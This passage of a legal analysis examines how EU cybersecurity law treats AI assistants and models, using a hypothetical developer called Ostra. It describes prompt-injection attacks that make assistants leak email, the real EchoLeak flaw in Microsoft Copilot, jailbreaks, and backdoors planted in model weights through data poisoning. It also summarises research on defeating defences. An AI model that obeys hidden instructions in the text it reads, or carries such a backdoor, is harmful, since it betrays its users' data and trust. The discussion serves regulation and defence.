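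Ostra's risk assessment and technical file would then have to cover the model as well as the app. If the website uses the same model, safeguards that Ostra builds into the model for the app will also protect the website's users. The exclusion of websites therefore matters less for large providers, which usually offer apps too, than for a company that has only a website.

The systems on which Ostra trains the model are probably not part of the product, because they resemble the build systems that the draft leaves out. An attacker could still poison the training data there, and the CRA requires manufacturers to design, develop and produce a secure product. An authority could therefore ask Ostra how it protected the finished model from poisoned data, without treating the training systems as part of the phone app.

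The exemption for products on sale before December 2027 also gives existing apps an advantage. Under the guidance, a company places a version of its software on the market when it first offers that version, and later downloads do not count as new placements. If Ostra releases a version in November 2027, someone who downloads it the following March gets an app that is exempt from all of the Act's requirements except the reporting duty.

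The exemption ends if Ostra makes a "substantial modification", meaning a change, whatever its size, that affects compliance with Annex I or alters the product's intended purpose. A new model that only writes more fluently might not count, but one that lets the assistant make payments could bring risks that Ostra did not foresee in its original assessment. Ostra would then have to bring only the modified part into compliance, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026). That could still be a large task if the modified part is the model.

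#### Another firm's app

Suppose Marlin, a small travel company, makes an app that sends customers' questions to Ostra's model and displays the replies. Marlin is the manufacturer because it markets the app under its own name. The app needs the model, but Marlin only licenses access to it, so the model is not part of Marlin's product. This is true even if Ostra adjusts the model slightly for Marlin. The model would be part of the product only if Ostra had built it solely for Marlin, to Marlin's specifications, and Marlin owned it.

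The closest example in the draft is a customer-support chat that a bank buys from another company and integrates into its app. An attacker might use the chat to impersonate the bank or send customers malicious content. The European Commission suggests that the bank isolate the chat from its core banking features, control what data passes between them and validate the content. Marlin could similarly block the assistant's access to stored card details and require customers to confirm each booking.

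Accounts of the final guidance indicate that the Commission kept this rule. According to Schutzwerk, a general storage service from an outside provider is normally not part of the product, but the manufacturer must assess it like any component, with due diligence in proportion to the risk. Thomas Murray also distinguishes remote processing that belongs to the product from outside services that call for due diligence.

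For due diligence, the manufacturer first works out what the product needs from the component, then checks whether the component provides it, using the supplier's documents and, where appropriate, its own tests. For cloud services, the draft accepts evidence such as an ISO 27001 certificate for information security management or proof that the supplier meets its NIS2 duties. It also suggests contract terms in which the supplier promises to handle vulnerabilities adequately. Such evidence could show that Ostra runs its servers carefully, but it would be little help in judging whether the model obeys instructions hidden in a hotel review, so Marlin would need to test that within its own app.

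Ostra may also replace the model at any time. Under the draft, even a major change to an outside service is not a substantial modification of the product that uses it, because the change is not the manufacturer's responsibility. Marlin would not have to repeat its conformity assessment, but it might have to update its risk assessment, strengthen its safeguards or find another supplier. The draft encourages manufacturers to make sure suppliers tell them about changes, but a small customer may have trouble getting a large AI company to promise this.

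Ostra has no CRA duties for the interface it sells to Marlin, because the interface is a service. The CRA therefore puts the legal responsibility on Marlin, which can filter the model's output and restrict what the app does but cannot retrain the model. This partly supports Novelli and colleagues' supply-chain argument for revision. The argument is strongest where a company sells access to its model only as a service. If Ostra also has a phone app, it already has to secure the model for that product.

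The Act divides the reporting duty in the same way. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer must report a flaw in someone else's component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. If criminals exploit a flaw in Ostra's model through a rival travel app, the rival must report the attack but Marlin need not. The authorities may therefore learn of a weakness in a widely used model through separate reports from small customers.

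### Core functionality and the stricter categories

Ostra's browser has an agent that can click through websites and fill in forms for the user. Unlike the phone app, the browser is an important product under Annex III. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025), which describes the annex's categories, includes "browsers with AI agent integration" among browsers. This regulation is binding, unlike the guidance.

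A product belongs to one of these categories if its core functionality matches the category's description. The guidance defines core functionality as the main features without which the product would not fulfil its intended purpose. A product has only one core functionality when it is classified, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, and the manufacturer identifies it in the technical file. Orrick adds that promotional material can help establish what that is. A company that advertises its software as a browser would therefore find it hard to convince an authority that the software is mainly something else.

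Extra functions do not change a product's category. An operating system remains an operating system if it includes a calculator and, by the same logic, if it includes an AI assistant. A product also does not become an "important product" under the Act just because one of its components is. The European Commission gives the example of a news app with an embedded browser. The app does not have to go through the procedure for browsers, but its manufacturer must still consider the browser's security. Ostra's phone app could likewise open web pages while answering a question without becoming a browser.

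Some AI products will be hard to classify. The Commission describes browsers as software that lets end users access, render and interact with web content. This description poorly fits an agent that visits online shops and returns only a finished order, because its user may never see a web page. An agent that shows each page and lets the user take over is much closer to a browser. An assistant that runs as a browser extension is a product in its own right, but if it relies on the browser to display pages, its core functionality is probably not that of a browser.

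Two other categories may seem to fit AI assistants. One is operating systems, which the European Commission describes as software that provides an interface to the hardware and controls how other programs run. The fact that thousands of apps depend on a language model does not mean that it does either of these things. Supporters of revision compare models to operating systems. That comparison may be a good reason to change Annex III, but it does not make models operating systems under the present wording.

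The other is "smart home general purpose virtual assistants". The description refers to products that communicate on the internet and process spoken or typed questions or tasks in natural language. Most chatbot apps do this, but the category's title limits it to the smart home. An assistant whose main function is to control home lighting and heating is a natural candidate, while a general assistant used to draft letters is not.

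AI products can also fall into categories unrelated to conversation. A program whose main function is to find malware using a model belongs with antivirus software. One that analyses security logs may be a "security information and event management system", another category in Annex III. Ostra's general chat app matches none of these descriptions, so Ostra can assess it without an outside body. Novelli and colleagues were therefore right that a model can be subject to different procedures in different products, though the procedure depends on the product's core functionality, not on the model.

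Ostra can avoid an outside examination of its browser if it follows a harmonised standard. This is a European technical standard, and once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to conform to the requirements it covers. None was available when the Commission published its guidance, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The standards body ETSI produced a draft for browsers, *Cybersecurity requirements for browsers* (2026), the following month.

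According to Orrick, the final standard need cover only the product's core functionality. The manufacturer may then assess the whole product itself if it follows the standard for that functionality and takes further measures against risks from the other functions. If the browser standard covered only ordinary browsing, Ostra could follow it for browsing and do its own assessment of the agent. The browser would then complete the procedure for important products without any outsider testing whether a malicious web page could take control of the agent.

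### Open-weight models

Ostra might also publish the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without Ostra's servers. How the CRA applies to the release depends on whether the weights are software, whether Ostra's licence is open source and whether Ostra makes money from it.

#### Whether weights are software

The CRA's definition of software refers to computer code. The draft guidance explains that code generally means machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code in a programming language. Weights are numbers that a separate program uses in its calculations, not code in either sense, so a file of weights on its own looks more like data.

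There is still a good argument for treating model weights as software. Instructions determine how an ordinary program behaves, but a language model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights. The program that runs them can be short and nearly identical for many models. If weights did not count as software, a company could place the most important part of its product outside the CRA by supplying it in a separate file.

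The Commission's treatment of printers supports the same reading. In the draft, a printer and its separately downloaded drivers form one product, because the printer cannot work without them. If Ostra supplies a program together with the weights it needs, the two likewise seem to form one product. The doubt therefore mainly concerns weights Ostra publishes alone, for use with other people's software. Only the Court of Justice could settle it for certain.

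#### When a free release counts as placing on the market

If the weights are software, their coverage under the CRA still depends on whether Ostra has placed them on the market. A free release can count if it is commercial, but the CRA's main duties mostly do not apply to open-source software that earns its publisher no money.

To qualify, the publisher must share the source code openly, under a licence that lets everyone use, modify and redistribute the software. According to the Cybersecurity Coalition, the final guidance accepts more of the common ways developers share code openly than the draft did. But a licence that forbids commercial use or bars large competitors does not grant the full set of rights. Ostra could call a model under such a licence "open" and still not qualify. An authority would then have to consider whether the release was commercial, based on how regularly Ostra supplies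 such models and what it intends by supplying them.

It is also unclear what counts as a model's source code. Under a strict reading, Ostra might have to publish its training code and perhaps its data, since nobody could recreate the model without them. But the draft explains that people need source code to modify and reuse software, and developers can modify a model by training its weights further. If the rule is read in light of that purpose, publishing the weights and the code that runs them may be enough.

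Even if the release qualifies as open source, Ostra places the model on the market by charging for it, requiring users to hand over personal data for purposes such as advertising, or using it to sell something else. The European Commission's example of the last is a free VPN app through which users can pay for additional servers. Offering optional training or consultancy does not place the model on the market, and a donation link normally does not either.

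Many model developers would give away the weights and charge for access to the same model on their own servers. The draft treats free and paid versions of open-source software as different products, even if their code is almost identical, so charging for access would not by itself place the free weights on the market. That could change if the free download came with a program that steered users towards Ostra's paid service, because Ostra would then be in much the same position as the VPN's publisher.

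A company not subject to the main duties may still be an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use without placing it on the market. If Ostra keeps developing the free model and businesses build on it, Ostra is probably its steward. It would then need a cybersecurity policy and, if its engineers work on the model, would have to report any actively exploited vulnerabilities it learns of. If Ostra published the weights once and did no further work on them, it might have no duties under the Act.

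A company that builds the free weights into a product for sale has the full duties for that product. If Marlin ran Ostra's weights on rented servers and connected them to its travel app, Marlin's server software would be part of the app, and the weights would be a component of the app. Marlin would have more control than when it called Ostra's service, because nobody could replace the model without its knowledge, but it would also have to deal with any weakness that Ostra did not fix.

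#### Whether fine-tuning makes someone a manufacturer

Developers often fine-tune an open model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular task. Fine-tuning alone does not make someone a manufacturer. A hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own staff has not supplied it to the market, and a student who publishes a fine-tuned version under an open-source licence without making money from it is generally also outside the CRA.

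Someone who sells a fine-tuned version of a model already on the market becomes a manufacturer if the fine-tuning amounts to a substantial modification. Training a model to write in the style of a law firm might not qualify, but training that makes it more willing to follow instructions in documents it reads could, because this creates a new way to attack it. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the seller's duties cover only the modified part if the change does not affect the security of the product as a whole. This limit may not help much with fine-tuning, which can change parameters throughout the model and leave no separate part to assess.

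Most commercial cases will not depend on whether a model was substantially modified. A company that combines a fine-tuned model with other components and sells the result under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole product, even if it only bought or adapted the components. If the original model was never on the market, a company that sells a fine-tuned version is the manufacturer even without substantial modification, because it is the first to place the model on the market.

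Fine-tuning may also affect who learns of a flaw. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must normally tell whoever maintains it. Under the guidance, this duty ends once the manufacturer stops depending on that maintainer for updates and repairs. That may be the case for a company that fine-tuned Ostra's model two years ago and has maintained its own copy since. If the company discovers a weakness its copy inherited from the original, it might have to protect its own customers without having to warn Ostra, whose model other companies may still be using.

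## Whether attacks on models count as vulnerabilities, and whether makers can fix them

Once an AI product falls under the CRA, its manufacturer's main security duties depend on what counts as a vulnerability. Article 3 of the CRA, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, has three definitions, each narrower than the one before:

- A *vulnerability* is a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit.
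- It is an *exploitable vulnerability* if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operational conditions.
- It is an *actively exploited vulnerability* if reliable evidence shows that an attacker has already used it in a system and that the "system owner" had not given permission.

None of these definitions requires a programming mistake or an available fix. "Susceptibility" describes fairly well how a model tends to follow instructions it finds in a document. The CRA takes "cyber threat" from an earlier EU law, the Cybersecurity Act, where it covers anything that could harm information systems, their users or other people. The third definition is harder to apply to AI because the CRA does not define "system owner", and several people may own parts of the system behind an assistant.

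### Three attacks and the system owner

An indirect prompt injection that leaks a user's mail fits all three definitions. Suppose a woman lets Ostra's phone app read and send her email, and an instruction hidden in one message makes the assistant forward her invoices to a stranger. Anyone who knows her address can exploit this weakness. She owns the phone, a mail company owns the servers that hold her mailbox, and Ostra owns or rents the servers that run the model. None of them gave the stranger permission, so it doesn't matter which one is the system owner. Her permission for the assistant to send email doesn't change this, because she allowed it to act for her, and Annex I requires protection against any manipulation of data or commands "not authorised by the user".

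A jailbreak is harder to classify. Suppose a user gets Ostra's model to write a fraud letter that Ostra trained it to refuse. The weakness might meet the first definition, because a cyber threat can include harm to other people, such as the pensioners who receive the letter. But the closest requirement in Annex I concerns manipulation that the user has not authorised, and here the user is manipulating the model. Most of Annex I is also meant to protect data and devices, which the letter does not affect.

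Whether the man had permission depends on where the model runs. If it runs on Ostra's servers, Ostra is the natural system owner. If Ostra's terms of use forbid fraud, an authority could argue that he lacked permission. But he was allowed to send prompts, and it would be odd if every breach of a company's terms became a reportable attack. If he runs downloaded weights on his own computer, he is the system owner and needs no one else's permission. The same prompt could therefore count as active exploitation on Ostra's servers but not on his own computer.

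It would be more sensible to classify jailbreaks by their effects. A jailbreak that exposes other customers' conversations or runs code on Ostra's servers is a security breach like any other, while one that only produces forbidden text is misuse, which has little to do with the CRA.

Some file formats allow a poisoned model file to carry program code that runs when someone opens it, which is a conventional security problem. The danger can also be in the weights, if an attacker has trained the model to behave normally until its input contains a certain phrase and then to ignore its restrictions. If Marlin, the travel company, builds such a model into its app, the app has a vulnerability that the attacker knows how to use. Although Marlin is the system owner and chose to install the file, it did not agree to let an attacker control its travel assistant.

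Until someone uses the phrase, however, there may be evidence only that an attacker planted the weakness, not that anyone exploited it. Marlin might still have to report it under the separate duty for severe incidents. An incident can be severe if it is capable of harming a product's ability to protect sensitive data, even if it hasn't yet done so.

### Why no patch removes the weakness

Because a language model reads instructions and data as one text, training can only make it less likely to follow instructions that appear in the data. Nobody can test every way of phrasing an instruction. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as fully as they did similar attacks on databases. OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and called a full solution unlikely in *Continuously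 hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection* (2025), a post about its browser.

Developers can still fix specific routes of attack. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security described a flaw it called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put confidential data in a web address. The employee's software then loaded that address automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

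Microsoft rated the flaw critical, repaired it on its own servers, and entered it in the international list of known vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. The industry therefore treats at least some injections as vulnerabilities in the ordinary sense. But the repair closed only one route by which data could leave, and Copilot's model still processes instructions and emails as a single text. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, so it would not have had to report the flaw even if the CRA's reporting duty had applied in 2025.

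#### How well defences hold

Many defences look strong until someone attacks them with knowledge of how they work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers used automated attacks that adapt to the defence by trying a prompt, measuring how close it came to working and improving it. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 people, who got past every defence they faced.

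The attackers in these tests had plenty of computing power and many attempts, which a small-time fraudster may not have. But the results show that blocking most attacks on a fixed list of old ones is poor evidence of security.

AI companies also publish attack success rates for their own models. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 included a test by the security company Gray Swan that used only strong prompt injections. Attackers succeeded at least once in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63.0% with a hundred.

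If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.047, that gives 38% for ten attempts, close to the measured figure, but 99% for a hundred, far above the measured 63%. This gap suggests that attacks succeed within a few attempts in some situations and fail even after many in others. A manufacturer could learn more from finding out which situations are weak than from the average success rate.

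Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a technical report published with the model in February 2026, shows that attack success rates vary widely with the setting. In a restricted programming environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so these figures don't describe its current products. But the variation shows that a success rate for a model alone is a poor guide to the security of a product built on it, which supports the CRA's focus on products.

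#### How little poison a model needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) studied how many harmful documents an attacker must get into a model's training data. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents meant to make each model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

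About 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, although the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the experiment does not show that 250 documents could make a large commercial model leak data. An attacker must also get the documents past the developer's filters. But the finding weakens the argument that a provider is safe because it trains on so much text. Poisoning is also difficult to repair, because a provider that discovers it after training cannot delete the documents from the finished weights. The provider may have to train the model further or start from an earlier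 version.

### What a maker can do instead

A manufacturer that cannot stop every injection can still limit what a misled model can do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) identified three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private information, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. An assistant that lacks any one of them cannot leak email in this way. For example, Ostra could let its assistant read and summarise email but not send any, and block it from loading web addresses it has written.

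A less drastic measure is to have the assistant ask the user before it sends anything. This works if each request clearly shows the recipient and the attachment, and if requests are rare enough that people read them. Someone who approves forty harmless requests a day may well approve the next one without looking.

Developers can also keep untrusted text away from the part of the system that makes decisions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL that does this. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Marta's latest invoice to the accountant. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads Marta's message and extracts what the program needs, but it cannot send anything or change the program. Ordinary software then runs the program and tracks the origin of each piece of data,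 so it can refuse to send the invoice to an address that came from a stranger's email.

With this protection, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of AI agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a modest loss for a guarantee that does not depend on the model behaving correctly. The guarantee covers only the system's actions, so hidden text could still make a summary misleading. Someone also has to write the rules about which data may go where.

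### The CRA's duties applied to a model

Annex I requires a product to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when the manufacturer places it on the market. Under the March draft of the European Commission's guidance, a vulnerability is known if it appears in a public database, if reliable media have reported it prominently, or if the manufacturer has learned of it from a researcher or its own tests. Language models are widely known in the industry to be open to prompt injection, so a very literal reading of Annex I would bar manufacturers from selling any assistant that reads email.

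There are good reasons to read the requirement less strictly, since it applies on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment and a vulnerability that works only in a laboratory does not count as exploitable. The draft also calls for the manufacturer to investigate whether a reported flaw affects its own product. Ostra could therefore launch an assistant whose model is open to manipulation if the software around the model keeps attackers from exploiting that weakness, but not one with a known, working method of leaking mail through a hidden instruction.

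An assistant that attackers can fool once in a hundred attempts is a harder case. An attacker who sent one message to each of 100,000 users would expect about 1,000 leaks, so the weakness is exploitable in practice. The CRA sets no numerical limit that Ostra could use to decide what rate is low enough.

#### Repairs and updates

After launch, Ostra must "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay". Mitigation may be enough, although "remediate" might suggest a complete fix, because another part of Annex I refers to vulnerabilities that are "fixed or mitigated" and the reporting rules also allow for mitigating measures. A manufacturer that adds a confirmation step can therefore argue that it has met this duty, even though the model can still be manipulated.

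Two of the rules on updates fit models less well. Where technically feasible, the manufacturer must provide new security updates separately from updates that change functions. This is simple for a filter outside the model, but retraining a model to resist injections can also change how it answers harmless questions. Retraining may also count as a substantial modification. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, a security update does not count as one under the guidance if it leaves the product's purpose unchanged and introduces no new cybersecurity risks, even if the technical changes are significant. Ostra would have to test the retrained model to know whether it meets those conditions.

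The other rule requires a manufacturer to publish information about the vulnerabilities it has fixed, but allows it to wait until users have had the chance to install the update if earlier publication would be too dangerous. Waiting may not be enough if the fix stops one form of an injection but close variants still work, because a detailed description could then help attackers even after every user has updated. Ostra can reduce this risk by describing the flaw and its effects but leaving out the prompt, which Annex I does not require it to publish.

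#### Testing and remaining risk

Manufacturers must also test their products regularly. Orrick explains that under the final guidance, a manufacturer must check whether new threats call for new tests, not just repeat the old ones, and must test more often when the risk is higher. This suits language models well. If Ostra kept testing only the attacks it used at launch, it could record excellent results for years while attackers switched to newer methods that work.

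The guidance's rule on remaining risks applies directly to flaws nobody can patch. A manufacturer may sell a product only if it has reduced the remaining risks enough to meet the essential requirements. If available measures can't achieve this, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. Orrick notes that the manufacturer's own risk tolerance, commercial strategy and costs do not determine how much risk is acceptable.

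The March draft also prevents manufacturers from passing the risk to users. Instructions can help people use a product safely, but they cannot make up for design shortcomings. Ostra could not meet its duty by warning users that the assistant may follow hidden instructions and telling them to check what it sends. It might have to stop the assistant from sending email on its own, even if customers like that feature and competitors offer it.

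Under this rule, an authority can already demand a safer design when there is no patch, which weakens the argument that the CRA fails for AI because it assumes every flaw has one. But the CRA gives no way to tell how safe the design must be. One manufacturer may think a confirmation step is enough, another may adopt something like CaMeL, and each can sign its own declaration of conformity. Novelli and colleagues' proposal for rules that match safeguards to a model's exposure would address that uncertainty, though a good technical standard might too.

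### Reporting the mail leak

Suppose the woman complains to Ostra on Monday 5 October 2026 that her invoices have reached a stranger. The reporting duty already applies by then, but Ostra doesn't yet know whether the cause was its assistant, a stolen password or her own mistake. According to Orrick, the final guidance interprets "becoming aware" in line with EU guidelines on data breaches, under which an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. Ostra's engineers find the hidden instruction and the assistant's response in their logs at 10:00 on Tuesday, so the time limit for reporting runs from then.

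On Monday, 12 October, Ostra releases an update that makes the assistant ask before it forwards a message. The table shows what Ostra must report.

| Report | Latest time | What Ostra would report |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Wednesday 7 October, 10:00 | Attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in the app, and the EU countries where Ostra knows the app is available |
| Notification | Friday 9 October, 10:00 | The general nature of the injection, what Ostra has done so far, and what users can do, such as turning off email access |
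| Final report | Monday 26 October | The severity and impact, anything known about the attacker, and details of the update |

Ostra would have to submit its final report within 14 days of releasing a "corrective or mitigating measure", even if that measure did not fix the underlying weakness. If Ostra found no useful measure, the final report would not fall due, but the national incident response team could ask for an interim one. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet on the reporting platform, explains that the national team receiving a report passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. The team can delay this in exceptional circumstances.

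When Ostra informs its users, the March draft allows it to give technical details only to the people who need them, because publishing the details could lead to further attacks.

The CRA is less clear about what happens if a differently worded message defeats the update in November, because it does not explain how to count vulnerabilities. If every wording is a new vulnerability, Ostra could have to keep filing reports about what is really one problem. If all prompt injections are a single vulnerability, one report in October might excuse it from reporting much worse attacks later. A workable compromise would be to count each distinct route by which an attacker reaches data and gets it out, much as Microsoft did when it assigned a number to the Copilot flaw.

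The duty also depends on evidence. After an injection, the mail company sees an ordinary message sent from the woman's account by an app she has authorised. Only Ostra's logs may show that the instruction came from a stranger. From December 2027, Annex I will require products to record relevant internal activity, with an opt-out for users. Until then, a company that keeps few logs may find little to report.

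#### What is known since September

*ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reported on 14 September that the platform was live. No public figures appear to exist yet on how many reports it has received or how many concern AI. Manufacturers send reports confidentially to the authorities, so the lack of figures is weak evidence about how often attacks occur.

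The CRA requires ENISA to report every two years on emerging trends from these notifications, and the first report is due by September 2028. Unless the authorities publish figures earlier, legislators considering a revision before then will have to rely on laboratory tests and on incidents that companies or researchers choose to disclose.

### Whether models and certificates can be trusted at all

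*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (Ludvigsen, 2025) objects more broadly to the growing use of language models in building security systems. Ludvigsen argues that this conflicts with good security practice and with legal obligations, because the models work by statistical inference and cannot adapt to a malfunction as a person can. Ludvigsen thinks symbolic AI would avoid most of these weaknesses because it follows explicit rules and is therefore predictable, although its decisions can also be hard to trace. Ludvigsen recommends surrounding language models with secondary systems, meeting security norms beyond the legal minimum, and in some situations not using the models at all.

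Ludvigsen's case is strongest for tasks that a conventional program can do, such as checking a password. But explicit rules can't summarise an unfamiliar letter or answer an open question about it, so replacing the model would often mean giving up the product. The evidence that models are poor programmers is also dated. Ludvigsen cites studies of the coding assistant Copilot from 2022 and 2023, and models have since become far better at writing software. Better programming doesn't solve prompt injection, though, and for that problem Ludvigsen's secondary systems resemble the design changes that the CRA can already require.

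Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, makes a different argument, about AI as the attacker. Mayoral-Vilches, of the company Alias Robotics, sets aside the question of whether prompt injection fits the CRA and asks what happens when AI agents search every kind of product for flaws. On this account, the CRA rests on four assumptions:

- finding flaws takes scarce human skill;
- a manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day it is sold;
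- attacks are rare enough to notice individually;
- repairs can keep up with discoveries.

Mayoral-Vilches thinks the CRA can still work if the first assumption fails, because manufacturers can deal with the most serious flaws first and document their choices. But if the other three fail, a certificate would be misleading. An agent might find a serious flaw in a product a week after it passed its assessment, even though the product hadn't changed.

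The evidence for faster attacks is substantial. Mayoral-Vilches cites an analysis of 3,549 vulnerabilities paired with working exploits, which found that the median time from disclosure to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. The analysis covers only vulnerabilities for which someone produced an exploit, so it doesn't show that attackers use half of all flaws immediately. In a 2024 experiment, an agent running on GPT-4 exploited 87% of fifteen known flaws when given their published descriptions, but only 7% without them. AI has improved greatly since then, so the 7% figure is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

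However, the CRA relies less on the original certificate than this argument implies. Throughout the support period, the manufacturer must keep testing the product, update its risk assessment and repair vulnerabilities. If it has reason to believe that the product no longer meets the essential requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the product. The manufacturer must therefore repair a flaw that an AI agent discovers a week after launch.

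Mayoral-Vilches replies that manufacturers working at human speed will fall behind attackers, and proposes that AI agents test and defend products continuously. The paper supports this with trials of such a defender on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawnmower. The defender belongs to a line of technology that Alias Robotics develops, so the company has a commercial interest in the proposal. The proposal may still be sound, and Annex I does not prevent manufacturers from adopting it. Legislators would need to amend the CRA only if they wanted to make continuous testing by AI compulsory.

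Continuous testing would help with AI products too, because attackers can use models to generate new injections as quickly as developers block old ones. But testing cannot make a susceptible model reliably separate instructions from data. Ostra could learn from a test in March that attackers have found a way past the defences it chose in January, but it would still have to decide whether its assistant should be able to send email at all.

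## Whether the AI Act fills the security gap

The AI Act has two articles on security. Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Both deal with attacks on AI more directly than the CRA does. But most chatbots and models fall under neither, and Article 15 will not apply to anything before December 2027. Companies that run AI as an online service may also have duties under the NIS2 Directive, though these concern the company's systems more than the behaviour of its model.

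### Article 15 and high-risk systems

A high-risk system must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Suppose a company called Heron uses Ostra's language model in a tool that ranks job applications. If the tool misreads a nurse's CV and puts her near the bottom, the problem is accuracy. If it gives nonsensical rankings whenever a CV has two columns, the problem is robustness. If an applicant hides a line in white letters telling the model to rank him first, and the model does so, the problem is cybersecurity.

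Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who try to alter their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err), attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws". Recital 76 also mentions membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data.

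Article 15 does not list prompt injection, but the hidden line in the CV is an input designed to make the model err, and the applicant is an outsider trying to change the result. Heron would struggle to argue that the article does not cover it.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the Act does not define "model flaws", one of the terms in the list. A language model's tendency to follow instructions in a document could count as a flaw or simply as a property of the technology. The paper also criticises the cybersecurity paragraph for mentioning only technical solutions and no organisational measures, such as limiting which employees may change the training data. That omission may matter little in practice, because other articles require providers of high-risk systems to have risk management and quality management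 systems, both of which can include such measures.

#### How CRA compliance counts towards Article 15

If Heron sells its tool as software that employers install, the tool is also a product with digital elements. Article 12 of the CRA then lets Heron satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act by complying with the CRA. To do this, the tool must meet Part I of the CRA's Annex I, its procedures for handling vulnerabilities must meet Part II, and Heron's CRA declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

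Because of the last condition, Heron cannot rely on a declaration that covers passwords and updates but ignores hidden text in CVs. Article 12 saves the company a second set of paperwork, but the company must still address the attacks listed in Article 15. It must also show separately that the tool is accurate and robust, because Article 12 does not change those requirements, and a tool that outsiders cannot manipulate could still fail the AI Act if it ranks people badly.

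The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, copied this rule into the Act as Article 42(3). According to the Omnibus's recitals, legislators wanted to make the link more visible without changing it.

Both laws can also govern how a product is assessed. A high-risk product normally goes through the AI Act's procedure, which for recruitment software is a self-assessment. If the product is also an important or critical product under the CRA, the CRA's stricter procedure applies to its cybersecurity. This prevents a manufacturer from avoiding an outside examination just because its product is also a high-risk AI system.

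An important product under the CRA is not automatically a high-risk AI system. The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk based on a list of sensitive uses and the product laws in its Annex I, which do not include the CRA. Ostra's browser with a built-in agent is an important product, but Article 15 applies to it only if Ostra intends it for one of the listed uses.

#### What recital 51 of the CRA can do

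The CRA mentions attacks on AI models in recital 51, but not in its binding text. Under that recital, the risk assessment for a high-risk AI product should consider attempts by outsiders to alter its behaviour, including "data poisoning or adversarial attacks". Recital 77 of the AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains the same phrase.

A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice held that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from a law's provisions. If Annex I did not cover data poisoning at all, recital 51 could not add it.

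Recital 51 concerns only high-risk products, and Ostra's chat app is not one. Ostra would have a weak argument if it claimed that legislators knew about these attacks and, by mentioning them only for high-risk products, left them out for everything else. The passage explains what a manufacturer must assess if it wants its CRA compliance to count under Article 15, so it would have been odd to mention products to which that article does not apply.

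Recital 51 better supports a broader reading. It shows that legislators thought a CRA risk assessment could include data poisoning and adversarial attacks, and Annex I uses the same wording for every product. Recital 8 also describes the requirements as technology-neutral. An authority could therefore rely on Annex I itself to ask Ostra about hidden instructions in emails, and cite recital 51 in support. A court might still disagree, and expressly mentioning such attacks in the CRA would remove that doubt.

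### Article 55 and the most capable models

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test their models, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market by then into compliance.

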